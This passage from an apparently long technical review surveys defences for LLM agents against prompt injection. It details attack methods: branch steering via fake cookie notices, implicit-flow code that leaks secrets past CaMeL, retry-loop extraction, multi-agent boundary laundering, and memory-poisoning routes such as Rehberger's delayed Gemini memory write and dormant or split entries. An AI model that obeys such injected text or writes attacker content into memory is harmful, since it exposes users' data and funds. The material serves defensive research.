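One reply is that many tasks depend on data less than they seem to. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tested this idea on agents that operate a computer through its screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Planning in advance is hard for these agents because a click can log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer, whereas a call to an email tool always means the same thing. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) adds that many actions on a website become visible only after earlier ones.

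Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL so that its planner writes a complete plan with a branch for every situation it can foresee. At each step, a reader model describes the current screen. Another model, which has no tools, compares the description with a predicted condition, such as the presence of a cookie notice, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

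The group reports that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of an unprotected agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure comes from 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, where a task counted as completed if any of five independently written plans succeeded. A single plan completed 28%. The higher figure applies only if someone can pick the plan that works, and a failed attempt on a real computer may already have changed something.

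To save time and money, the researchers also limited the unprotected agent to 15 steps, and it scored 37.7% on the benchmark instead of the published 58.1%. Better planners may still narrow the gap. On a shared set of 60 tasks, three very different screen-reading models scored within 3.3 percentage points of one another after five attempts, which suggests that the planner mattered more than the screen-reading model.

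### Branch steering

A complete plan gives an attacker more opportunities for branch steering, which means using untrusted data to choose among the paths the plan permits. Suppose the invoice assistant's plan contains the step "if the supplier has changed banks, update the account number before paying". An attacker who gets the reader to answer yes can redirect the payment without adding any action to the plan.

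Foerster and colleagues built two attacks of this kind against their own system. Websites so often display cookie notices that the planner routinely includes a step to find and dismiss one. In the first attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The reader returns the advertisement's position, and the agent's click opens the attacker's site. The second attack alters the pixels of an advertisement so that the reader returns false coordinates with a plausible explanation.

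Policies offer little help here, because software can recognise a payment but cannot determine what a click at a given point will do. The researchers instead tested two defences based on redundancy. One compared the reader's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, and the other used a second model to check it. The structural check caught the fake notice in one format of advertisement but missed it in another. The second model could not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate tasks. The altered pixels evaded both defences, even at settings that produced many false alarms.

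An attacker must still find a harmful path in the plan and supply the false answers that lead to it. This is easier for a routine step, such as dismissing a notice, than for a transfer of funds that requires several consistent answers.

### Confining tool output to workers

Wen and colleagues handle changing plans differently. Their system, AgentSys, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after it receives the last result, but restricts what the result can contain. They found that injections were most dangerous early in a task. In undefended runs with four tool calls, an injection in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% in the second and 6% in the third. They attribute this to early injections staying in the context, where the model rereads them before every later decision.

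In AgentSys, the main agent declares in advance which fields it expects from each tool call, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent receives the raw output and this list of fields, but not the user's request. It fills in the fields and returns them, and the main agent never reads the rest of the output.

A worker may need further tools to find the information. If it requests one that could change something, a validator model compares the request with the user's task and the record of earlier calls, without reading any tool output. If the validator rejects the call, a third model deletes text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

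On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, AgentSys completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, and the attack success rate fell from 30.7% to 0.78%. Most of that drop came from isolation. Without the validator and the deletion step, the attack success rate was only 2.19%, but the agent completed fewer tasks (56.1%).

AgentSys gains this flexibility through a weaker boundary than CaMeL's. The main agent reads text fields such as names, which can still carry an injection. The validator checks only the workers' calls, so nothing reviews what the main agent does next. The main agent also accepts any reply in valid JSON, a standard data format, even if its fields differ from the declared ones.

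Wen and colleagues tested this opening with an injection that told the worker to add an extra field, and the attack success rate rose to 1.43%. An automated attacker that revised its failed attempts reached 2.06% overall and 6.9% on the banking tasks. They ran these adaptive tests only on GPT-4o mini, and no proof limits what a better attacker could achieve against AgentSys.

### Metering what the planner learns

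*Trident* combines replanning with a proof. Its planner can query the reader and revise the plan after each answer, but every query must have a finite list of possible answers. For the caterer's email, the planner queries whether there is an invoice and which of three approved suppliers sent it. The planner sees only names for the amount and any drafted reply, as in Willison's design. A third model writes the policy for the task using only trusted inputs.

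A monitor charges each answer to an influence budget, β. A question with *n* possible answers costs log₂ *n* bits, so the invoice question costs 1 bit and the supplier question about 1.58. A separate feedback budget, σ, covers signals that an attacker might trigger, such as a refused call. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions are fixed, then the answers and signals fully determine what the planner does next. The number of different runs that an attacker can cause, ignoring the hidden values, is therefore at most the number of different sequences of answers and signals:

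number of observable runs ≤ 2^(β + σ)

The two questions about the caterer allow 2 × 3 = 6 sequences. If both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change the plan.

This bound limits how many runs an attacker can choose from, but not the harm in any of them. One bit is enough for branch steering if the policy permits a harmful path. The bound is also loose for realistic tasks. Depending on the model, the median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million different runs. The experiments set both budgets too high to take effect, so the measured security came from hiding the text, the policies and the user's approvals.

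Across four models, Trident completed 54% to 74% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, while CaMeL completed 9% to 10% on the two models tested with both systems. Up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user granted every approval request, and none did if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Trident asked for approval about once per run. But it completed only 22% to 41% of the 18 tasks where the choice of actions depends on the content, so the objection about data-dependent tasks is weaker than before but still holds for the hardest ones.

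### Several agents

The separation can also fail when one agent delegates work to another, even if each has its own planner and reader. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, one that queried a database and one that sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

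The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the text as a hidden value, and their programs did not change. But the orchestrator's program put the summary, which contained the injection, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats incoming messages as requests from its user, so it read the injection and wrote a program that also sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

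They proved that this problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. In every such hierarchy, some request will make an agent's plan depend on untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction for the receiving planner and a set of named values that the planner does not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels when they pass to another agent, so a policy can still check them there.

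To test Multi-CaMeL, the group divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with Multi-CaMeL. Every success against the separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering. The researchers ran these tests without any policies, so the guarantee is only that an attacker can't add new actions. An attacker could still alter an address or influence which branch runs.

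On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL separately on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. The losses could be larger with policies switched on.

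Most of the failures happened because the orchestrator's planner wrote the program before seeing the data. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the requested equipment or dates and returned data for something similar. The program then used the substitute as if it were what the user had requested.

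## Labels that follow data through an agent

An attacker who can't add an action to an agent's plan may still be able to change the account number in a payment. CaMeL catches this by labelling values and checking the labels before each tool call. The general method is called information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning described its mathematics in 1976.

### Combining labels

An integrity label records how far the software trusts a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the two as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is a trust level. When a computation combines two values, the result has the label

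(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

Only someone who may read both inputs may read the result, and the result is only as trusted as its least trusted input.

Suppose the invoice assistant adds up a supplier's orders from the company's own records and takes the supplier's account number from an emailed invoice. It then puts both into a payment order:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
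| Total of £1,240 | Company's order records | Company, bank | Trusted |
| Account number | Emailed invoice | Company, bank, supplier | Untrusted |
| Payment order | Both of the above | Company, bank | Untrusted |

The payment tool is a sink, so the monitor checks the label before the call. Its policy requires a trusted order that the bank may read. The bank may read this order, but the order is untrusted, so the monitor refuses the payment. If the assistant takes the account number from the company's own supplier record instead, both inputs are trusted and the payment goes through.

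The monitor would also block emailing the order to the supplier, because the supplier is not permitted to read the total. The supplier probably knows the total already, but the label records only where the value came from and who may read it.

These checks do not depend on the wording of the invoice, so an attacker cannot get past them by writing a more persuasive email. Labelling a language model's output is harder than labelling an ordinary program's, because the program's code shows which inputs a result depends on, while a model's answer may depend on anything in its context. The safe assumption is that every answer has the combined label of the whole context, so a single untrusted email makes all the model's later answers untrusted.

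### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, which Microsoft researchers designed to limit this effect while keeping the ordinary agent loop. FIDES labels every message, tool call and result. If a tool result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner reads all other results directly, so FIDES hides less than a design that conceals every result.

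When the planner needs information from a hidden result, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed format. The label also records the answer's type, so a policy can be less strict with a yes-or-no answer than with free text. A policy engine outside the model checks the labels before each consequential call.

With these checks on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that its policies were meant to cover. It completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, and practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES. The protection therefore came from the checks, while hiding results helped the agent finish tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so these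 results do not cover description poisoning.

### Implicit flow

A label on a value can miss information that the value reveals indirectly, through an implicit flow. For example, if a program sends one message when a secret is true and another when it is false, the choice of message reveals the secret even if neither message contains it.

Dongol uses three small agents to demonstrate the problem. In each, a quarantined model reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, and the plan then sends the attacker a reply. One of the agents, Untagged Dual LLM, has no labels, so an injection in the email can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply.

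Tagged Dual LLM labels the notes private and the email public. The reply depends on both, so it is labeled private and the monitor blocks it. This keeps the notes from leaking whatever the quarantined model does, but it also blocks replies that contain nothing from the notes. An error message can safely name the blocked tool, but showing the attacker the blocked text would leak the notes.

Tagged Branch has the same labels and the same monitor, but its plan ends differently:

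```
answer = reader(notes, email)
if answer == 1:
    send("1")
else:
    send("0")
```

Both messages are constants in the program, so they are public and the monitor lets them through. An injection can make the reader answer 1 exactly when the notes contain 1, and the attacker learns whether they do from the message that arrives. Each such branch reveals one bit, so 14 of them can distinguish 16,384 possibilities, enough to identify any four-digit code.

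The usual remedy is a program-counter label, which records what the program's current position depends on. Every step inside a branch gets the label of the branch's condition as well as the labels of its inputs. In Tagged Branch, both calls to `send` would then be private, and the monitor would block them. *SPA* applies this rule when it checks a plan. CaMeL has an optional strict mode that also labels values with the conditions that control them, but Dongol modelled only the normal mode.

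FIDES does not track secrets through branches. For confidentiality, it guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Dongol points out that Tagged Branch satisfies explicit secrecy.

Branch steering is an implicit flow that affects integrity. Even when an untrusted email determines whether the invoice assistant sends a fixed sum to an approved supplier, the amount and the recipient are both trusted, so only the program-counter label shows that the email influenced the call.

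### LLMbda and the leaks in CaMeL

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) say in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that information-flow control is easy to get wrong. Their language for agents, LLMbda, has a program-counter label in every rule, and its noninterference theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run code.

Each conversation with the model has a label that combines the labels of all the messages sent to the model in that conversation. If the model replies with a program, the program runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label. A program the model wrote after reading an untrusted email can therefore produce only untrusted results.

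The proof compares a program with a modified version that skips a computation and substitutes a dummy value once the computation's label rises above what a chosen observer may see. The modified version never uses hidden data, so it behaves identically on two inputs that differ only in that data. It also produces each visible result with at least the original program's probability. Its probabilities are therefore upper limits on the original's for both inputs, so the original's visible results can differ between the inputs only to the extent that the program fails to finish. The group checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and the theorem applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model.

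CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found two ways to leak secrets through it. The first uses a pattern that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. In simplified form, the program is:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("attacker", "rich!")
```

CaMeL would block the email if it were directly inside the first condition, because that condition reads the secret balance. Here the secret reaches the email through `tmp` and `rich`. If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and is labelled secret, so the program skips the line that changes `rich`. CaMeL changes a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so `rich` remains true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email. The attacker can therefore tell whether the balance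 is high by whether the email arrives, even though `rich` is labelled public when the program checks it.

LLMbda prevents this kind of leak by stopping a program that tries to change something public in a branch that depends on secret data. Whether the program stops can still reveal one bit of information about that data.

The second leak can expose a whole secret instead of that single bit. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again when a program fails, and the loop doesn't track labels. A program can be written so that a policy blocks it only if a particular bit of a secret is 1. The loop can then extract the secret bit by bit by checking whether each attempt fails and adjusting the next one. The group also found that inserting an untrusted value into a text template made it trusted.

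To avoid the retry problem, the group's own agent, Randori, has the model write a program, run it against simulated tools and repair it until it works. The program runs on the real tools only after that.

With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, while CaMeL completed 67% without its policies and 37.5% with them. There were only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

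Most of those runs did not depend on labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the program for the user's task would not normally include the call that the attacker needs. Even in the other 47 pairs, attacks rarely succeeded without label checks. With its policies off, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 such attacks on MiMo-v2.5. This corrects the earlier statement that 138 attacks succeeded. The benchmark is therefore a better measure of how much label checks reduce usefulness than of how many attacks they prevent.

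Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies partly because its planner may endorse untrusted values, or relabel them as trusted, before it reads any real data. Without this permission, the share of tasks completed with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. Both successful attacks exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A second theorem shows that endorsement never weakens the protection of secrets, which limits the damage it can do.

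### Label creep

Combining labels can only leave them unchanged or make them stricter. This causes label creep, in which labels spread until the monitor blocks much of an agent's harmless work. Kravchenko and colleagues show that labels can tighten until nobody may read the agent's output and no sink that requires trust will accept it. Each tightening removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level, so with five possible readers and two trust levels, a label reaches this point after at most six tightenings. Reading more data cannot undo this, because new data never loosens a label.

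In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread among several agents. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive and measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, this share was about five percentage points higher when every message went through a central orchestrator than in an ideal layout, where agents that need to exchange data do so directly.

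Denser connections between agents reduced the spread, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss. Using more agents also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the agent count. Even the ideal layout could not prevent the loss, so the group concluded that agents also need a way to declassify information. The simulation included no language models and counted labels instead of failed tasks, so it does not show how much work a real agent would lose.

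Tests on working agents show that security policies can greatly reduce the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues cite results for TypeGuard, the system from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 AgentDojo messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them. Its designers observed that some of these tasks need data flows that no secure policy would permit.

One response is permissive propagation, which Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024. The software estimates which inputs influenced a model's answer and gives the answer only those inputs' labels. If ten documents are in the context but only two affected the answer, the other eight no longer restrict it. The method's safety depends on the estimate, because an untrusted document whose influence is missed would not pass its label to the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses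 a related idea, in which labels measure how much information an output carries about each input.

### Recovering from a refusal

APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) keeps the strict combining rule and looks for an authorised way around each refusal. Before a call runs, it computes the label that the agent would have afterwards. If a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, checking only the current label would let the call through, because the agent has not yet read the ledger.

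If the check fails, APPA searches the possible remedies that the deployment has registered:

- completing a missing prerequisite, such as an earlier step in the workflow
- obtaining approval for the exact call from a person or program authorised to give it
- applying a registered transformation, such as removing personal details
- performing the step in a temporary branch with its own copy of the context and label

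The search runs over a finite set of states, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that it finds a sequence of registered remedies whenever one exists. An approval applies to one call and does not change any labels, so an injection cannot use it to authorize another call.

An agent can use a temporary branch to read untrusted pages. A support agent, for example, might start a branch that reads a public bug report and returns only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. The agent then discards the branch, along with any injection in its context. An attacker can still use the report to make the branch return a false severity level, so someone has to decide whether the agent may treat the returned fields as trusted.

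On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows, APPA completed 87% to 91% of task runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. Removing the suggested remedies cut utility with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35%, and removing the temporary branches cut it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so in these tests the recovery steps made the agent more useful without making it less secure.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, look for problems before any tool runs. CaMeLoT converts a CaMeL program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path through them, to test rules about the whole plan. In one example, a plan reads a channel's messages, has the reader extract Bob's address and sends a message to it. The rule is

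always (the agent sends a direct message ⟹ the recipient is trusted)

The recipient came from the reader, so the model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT has the planner repair the plan. For the invoice assistant, the repaired plan could look up the account number in the supplier record. This loop also avoids the leak that CaMeL's retries allow, because no tool has run and the feedback contains neither secrets nor an attacker's text.

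CaMeLoT can also check the order of actions, such as whether a plan obtains approval before making a payment. It fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 integrity policies for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs. Confidentiality does too, because the list of people who may read a file can change, so CaMeLoT leaves it to CaMeL. CaMeLoT assumes a loop can repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

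### Writing the policies

All these systems rely on people to decide which sources are trustworthy, who may read each kind of data and what each tool should require. LLMbda's theorem covers a sink only if the developer of the tool library has labelled the sources correctly and put a check at the sink. APPA also requires descriptions of what each tool returns, lists of who may approve what, and the transformations that may change a label. In CaMeLoT, a model helps with some of this work by proposing rules for the user's task from a fixed list of forms, and ordinary code rejects any proposal that names an unknown tool.

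There is often no obviously correct policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Multi-CaMeL without policies partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many policies, and the choice would have affected their results. This effect can be large. When Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES for Bench-Corp, between 26% and 35% of attacks succeeded. Their policies did not express several of the rules that the benchmark tests, such as sending a document only to an exact recipient. On another benchmark, one configuration did not check what passed from the agent's memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded.

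People usually notice when a policy is too strict, because a task stops and somebody complains, but a policy that is too loose can go unnoticed. Suppose the company labels its supplier records as trusted, but suppliers can edit their own bank details through a web form. An attacker who gets into a supplier's account can enter a new bank account number, and the assistant will pay it without any check failing. Dongol similarly warns that calendars are not a trusted source if they accept invitations from outsiders.

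APPA treats a tool without a label as unknown, neither trusted nor untrusted. The agent can use the tool's results, but if a sink requires their label, APPA refuses the call unless a registered procedure can establish the label. This handles missing labels safely but does not detect incorrect ones.

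## How persistent memory prolongs an injection

A label protects a value only while it stays attached. If the invoice assistant saves an account number from an emailed invoice as a plain note, the number loses its label. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from. An injection that reaches memory therefore has to succeed only once to affect many later tasks.

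### What an agent stores

Dash and colleagues model memory as a store *S* with a write step *W* and a retrieval step *R*:

*W*: context → *S*

*R*: query → a subset of the entries in *S*

The write step turns part of the current context into a memory entry. The retrieval step selects entries for a new request, often because they are similar in meaning to it.

An agent can store facts, experiences and procedures in memory. Facts describe the user or the environment, such as a supplier's account number or the bookkeeper's preferred date format. Experiences record what the agent did in an earlier task and the result. Procedures, often called skills, are steps that the agent loads and follows when they match a task. Dash and colleagues consider procedures a more damaging target than facts, because a false fact can mislead the agent's decisions but a poisoned procedure tells it which actions to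 take.

A stored injection causes harm only if three things happen in order:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

Published studies measure different parts of this product, so a 90% rate in one may indicate less danger than a 40% rate in another.

### Four write routes

Dash and colleagues identify four routes into long-term memory. Each can make a stranger's text appear to come from the user, the organisation or the agent itself.

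The most direct way to plant an injection in memory is to tell the agent to save it. In one example, a web page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the second check at login. The agent saves this as a preference, and in later sessions the stranger's claim looks like the user's own choice.

Many agents also have a standing policy in their system prompt on what to save, such as anything relevant or important. An attacker can then get text saved without including an instruction to save it. For example, a document about network administration might state that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. If the model judges the statement useful, it stores the attacker's claim as the organisation's network policy.

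When a conversation ends or nears the context limit, the model condenses the history into a summary and the software saves it, a step called compaction. The prompts for this step typically don't tell the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. An attacker can make a claim more likely to reach the summary by repeating it in several wordings, since the model takes repetition as a sign of importance, and by adjusting a document's length so that compaction happens while the claim is still in the context. Because the summary is in the model's own words, the claim then looks like the agent's own conclusion. The role-probe experiments suggest that this disguise could be effective, since models relied heavily on style to identify their own text.

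Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable skill. If a hostile page got the agent to add a step to the task, such as sending a copy of a report to an outside address, that step can become part of the skill, and the agent will later follow it as a method that worked. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also revises its skills after using them. It treats a run without errors as confirmation that the skill works, so a malicious step can survive each revision while other steps come to depend on it.

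### Gemini and the "Summarize with AI" buttons

Techzine describes a demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to store a false memory that its user was 102 years old. Google and other developers later restricted memory writes. Google's Gemini generally would not call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted data.

Rehberger got around this restriction by delaying the write, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it. Hidden text in the document made Gemini end its summary with an instruction to save false details about the user, including an age, if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary then asked whether the user would like to learn more. When Rehberger answered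 "yes", Gemini saved the details, and in a later conversation it gave the false age as his.

The delay changed where the instruction seemed to come from. It moved from the document into Gemini's own reply, and then the user's "yes" made the memory write look like the user's request. Google rated the problem low in likelihood and impact. Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved entries when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the change. Rehberger recommended that an assistant ask for confirmation before any sensitive tool call once its context contains untrusted data, which is a less strict version of Dongol's fence.

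Companies have tried to alter assistants' memories for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. Clicking a link such as a "Summarize with AI" button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already in the input box to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. The text arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that followed role tags perfectly would attribute it to the user.

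These were legitimate businesses, and free tools let any website add such a button. The count covers attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many users clicked or how many memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports about its own Copilot. A successful attempt could still do more than promote a product, because an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments that strangers post there.

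### How much access the attacker needs

Early research on memory poisoning assumed that the attacker had access that someone outside a company normally lacks. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) point out in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that the attacker in AgentPoison (2024) could write directly to the memory store, while the one in MINJA (2025) could converse with the victim's agent.

The GhostWriter attack needs only an email, which might say that a colleague's address has changed. An assistant that monitors the inbox stores the false address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the email to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the malicious content, and it later affected their behaviour about 60% of the time. The high storage rate is unsurprising because such agents tend to keep every interaction.

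The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, but can guess. GhostWriter groups a public collection of business emails by topic to estimate likely requests, then favours wording for the malicious text *p* that scores highly on

score(*p*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*q*)), summed over the requests *q* in *T*

Here *T* is the set of likely requests, *E* converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how closely two such lists align. A high score makes retrieval more likely, even if the attacker cannot access the assistant's retrieval software.

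### Tests on two agents

To measure the write routes, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. Each attack puts hostile text in material that an agent handles during an ordinary task. After the session, a language model judge checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The benchmark then makes a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the stored text.

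On average across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, 50.46% of the attacks wrote the malicious content to memory. The paper calls this an attack success rate, although it counts writes rather than harm. Of the attacks that wrote to memory, 41.05% affected the later session.

These averages combine very different results for the two agents. OpenClaw stored 34% of the attacks and acted on 17% of those, while Hermes stored 67% and acted on 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, so most of the gap must come from the software around the model. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies stored memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, which gives injected text the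 role with the highest authority. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

The attack OpenClaw stored most often (68%) was Rehberger's method of waiting for the user's reply. The most effective attack on Hermes, at 85%, repeated a claim until compaction saved it. Poisoned skills, which only Hermes supports, reached memory 58% of the time and affected 62% of the later sessions.

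The results come from a single model, and part of the set-up was artificial. Hostile text from email, Slack and web pages arrived in a block labelled as external data, which the agent was told not to trust. Real agents receive this kind of text through tool calls and may have no warning, so the success rates could differ in practice.

### Why detectors miss poisoned facts

Dash and colleagues also ran four prompt injection detectors on the attacks. The best, a guard built on a 70-billion-parameter language model, raised false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. The other three also did much worse on ordinary-looking attacks.

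The sentence about re-entering passwords contains no command to detect and reads like a true statement about a network. Recognizing that it is false requires outside information, such as the real address of the login page. Retraining on memory attacks therefore helped little. For PIGuard, one of the classifiers that adaptive attacks had already beaten, it raised the detection rate from 38% to 48% and the false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

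Inspecting each entry just before storage can also miss harm that arises only when entries are combined. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who mentions in three separate conversations that a company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. Each statement is plausible, but together they lead the agent to send the company's software to the attacker's server.

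To show that the harm comes from the combination, the group removes entries from memory and measures how the model's response changes. Let *r* be the response with all the retrieved entries, *r*₋ᵢ the response without entry *i*, and *d* the distance between two responses. The influence of one entry is

Δᵢ = *d*(*r*, *r*₋ᵢ)

and the interaction between two entries is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − *d*(*r*, *r*₋ᵢⱼ)

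Suppose *d* is 1 when the response changes from harmful to harmless and 0 when it stays the same. If the attack needs both entries, removing one or both prevents it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries are duplicates and either is enough for the attack, only removing both prevents it, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Another kind of entry has no effect until a particular task comes up. One example is an instruction to blind-copy the month-end financial report to an outside address. The agent behaves normally until the end of the month, so tests of its ordinary behaviour don't reveal the problem. A strict rule against storing instructions from outsiders would still exclude this entry, because the instruction is also explicit.

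Gao and colleagues tested 1,227 such cases on ten models. Without defences, poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Checking entries as they were written to memory substantially reduced attacks that used a single harmful entry, but did not reliably stop split or dormant attacks.

### Following the poison across sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems while keeping the attack the same, whereas most benchmarks vary the attack and keep the memory software the same. It joins AgentDojo's tasks into 155 long runs, each a sequence of sessions that start with a fresh context but share a memory. The injected text appears in only one tool result, usually in the first session. The user then makes ordinary requests, and any later effect has to pass through memory.

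The benchmark measures storage, retrieval and behaviour separately. A run counts as affected if the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one session after the injection. These are the results for 93 runs that each stayed within one kind of work, using GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Memory system | What it stores | Plain text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs affected, plain text | Runs affected, optimised text |
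|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | A hierarchy with a permanent core | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the systems stored nearly every injection, so storage alone does not explain the differences in behaviour. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the malicious text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which left the text out. Mem0 may have lost some injections because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest. Even among tasks that retrieved the injection, only about a quarter did what the attacker wanted with plain text,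 and 14% did with Mem0.

A language model produced the optimised text by repeatedly revising the injection, using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs. For Letta, this raised the retrieval rate only from 65% to 72%, but it raised the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action from 24% to 64%. Optimised text also worked on three other models without further tuning.

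Counting affected runs can understate the damage in each one. With optimised text, Letta had fewer affected runs than Memora (51% against 67%), but a larger share of its later tasks went wrong (46% against 30%).

Malicious memories can also multiply, because when an agent acts on one, the record of that task may become a new memory with the same content. In A-MEM with optimised text, 63% of the poisoned retrievals included at least one such later copy. Removing the original entry would leave these copies in place, unless the software recorded what each memory was derived from. Several entries that agree can make a malicious instruction look like an established practice.

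A fuller memory weakens the attack. In 31 of the runs, the agent began with a memory of about 50 harmless conversations, and the injection arrived afterwards. In every system, the malicious entry was retrieved less and affected later tasks less than in the same task sequences without this history, because it competed with more entries for retrieval. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and none of its later tasks were affected. Memora did worst, with at least one affected task in 45% of runs, although only 5% of its later tasks were affected overall.

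This experiment measures the effect of harmless memories that existed before the injection, not those that accumulate afterward. In long runs without the earlier conversations, the attack weakened in four of the systems as more sessions passed. In Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the injection, probably because Letta's permanent core memory supplies the same text to every session.

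### Sleeper memories

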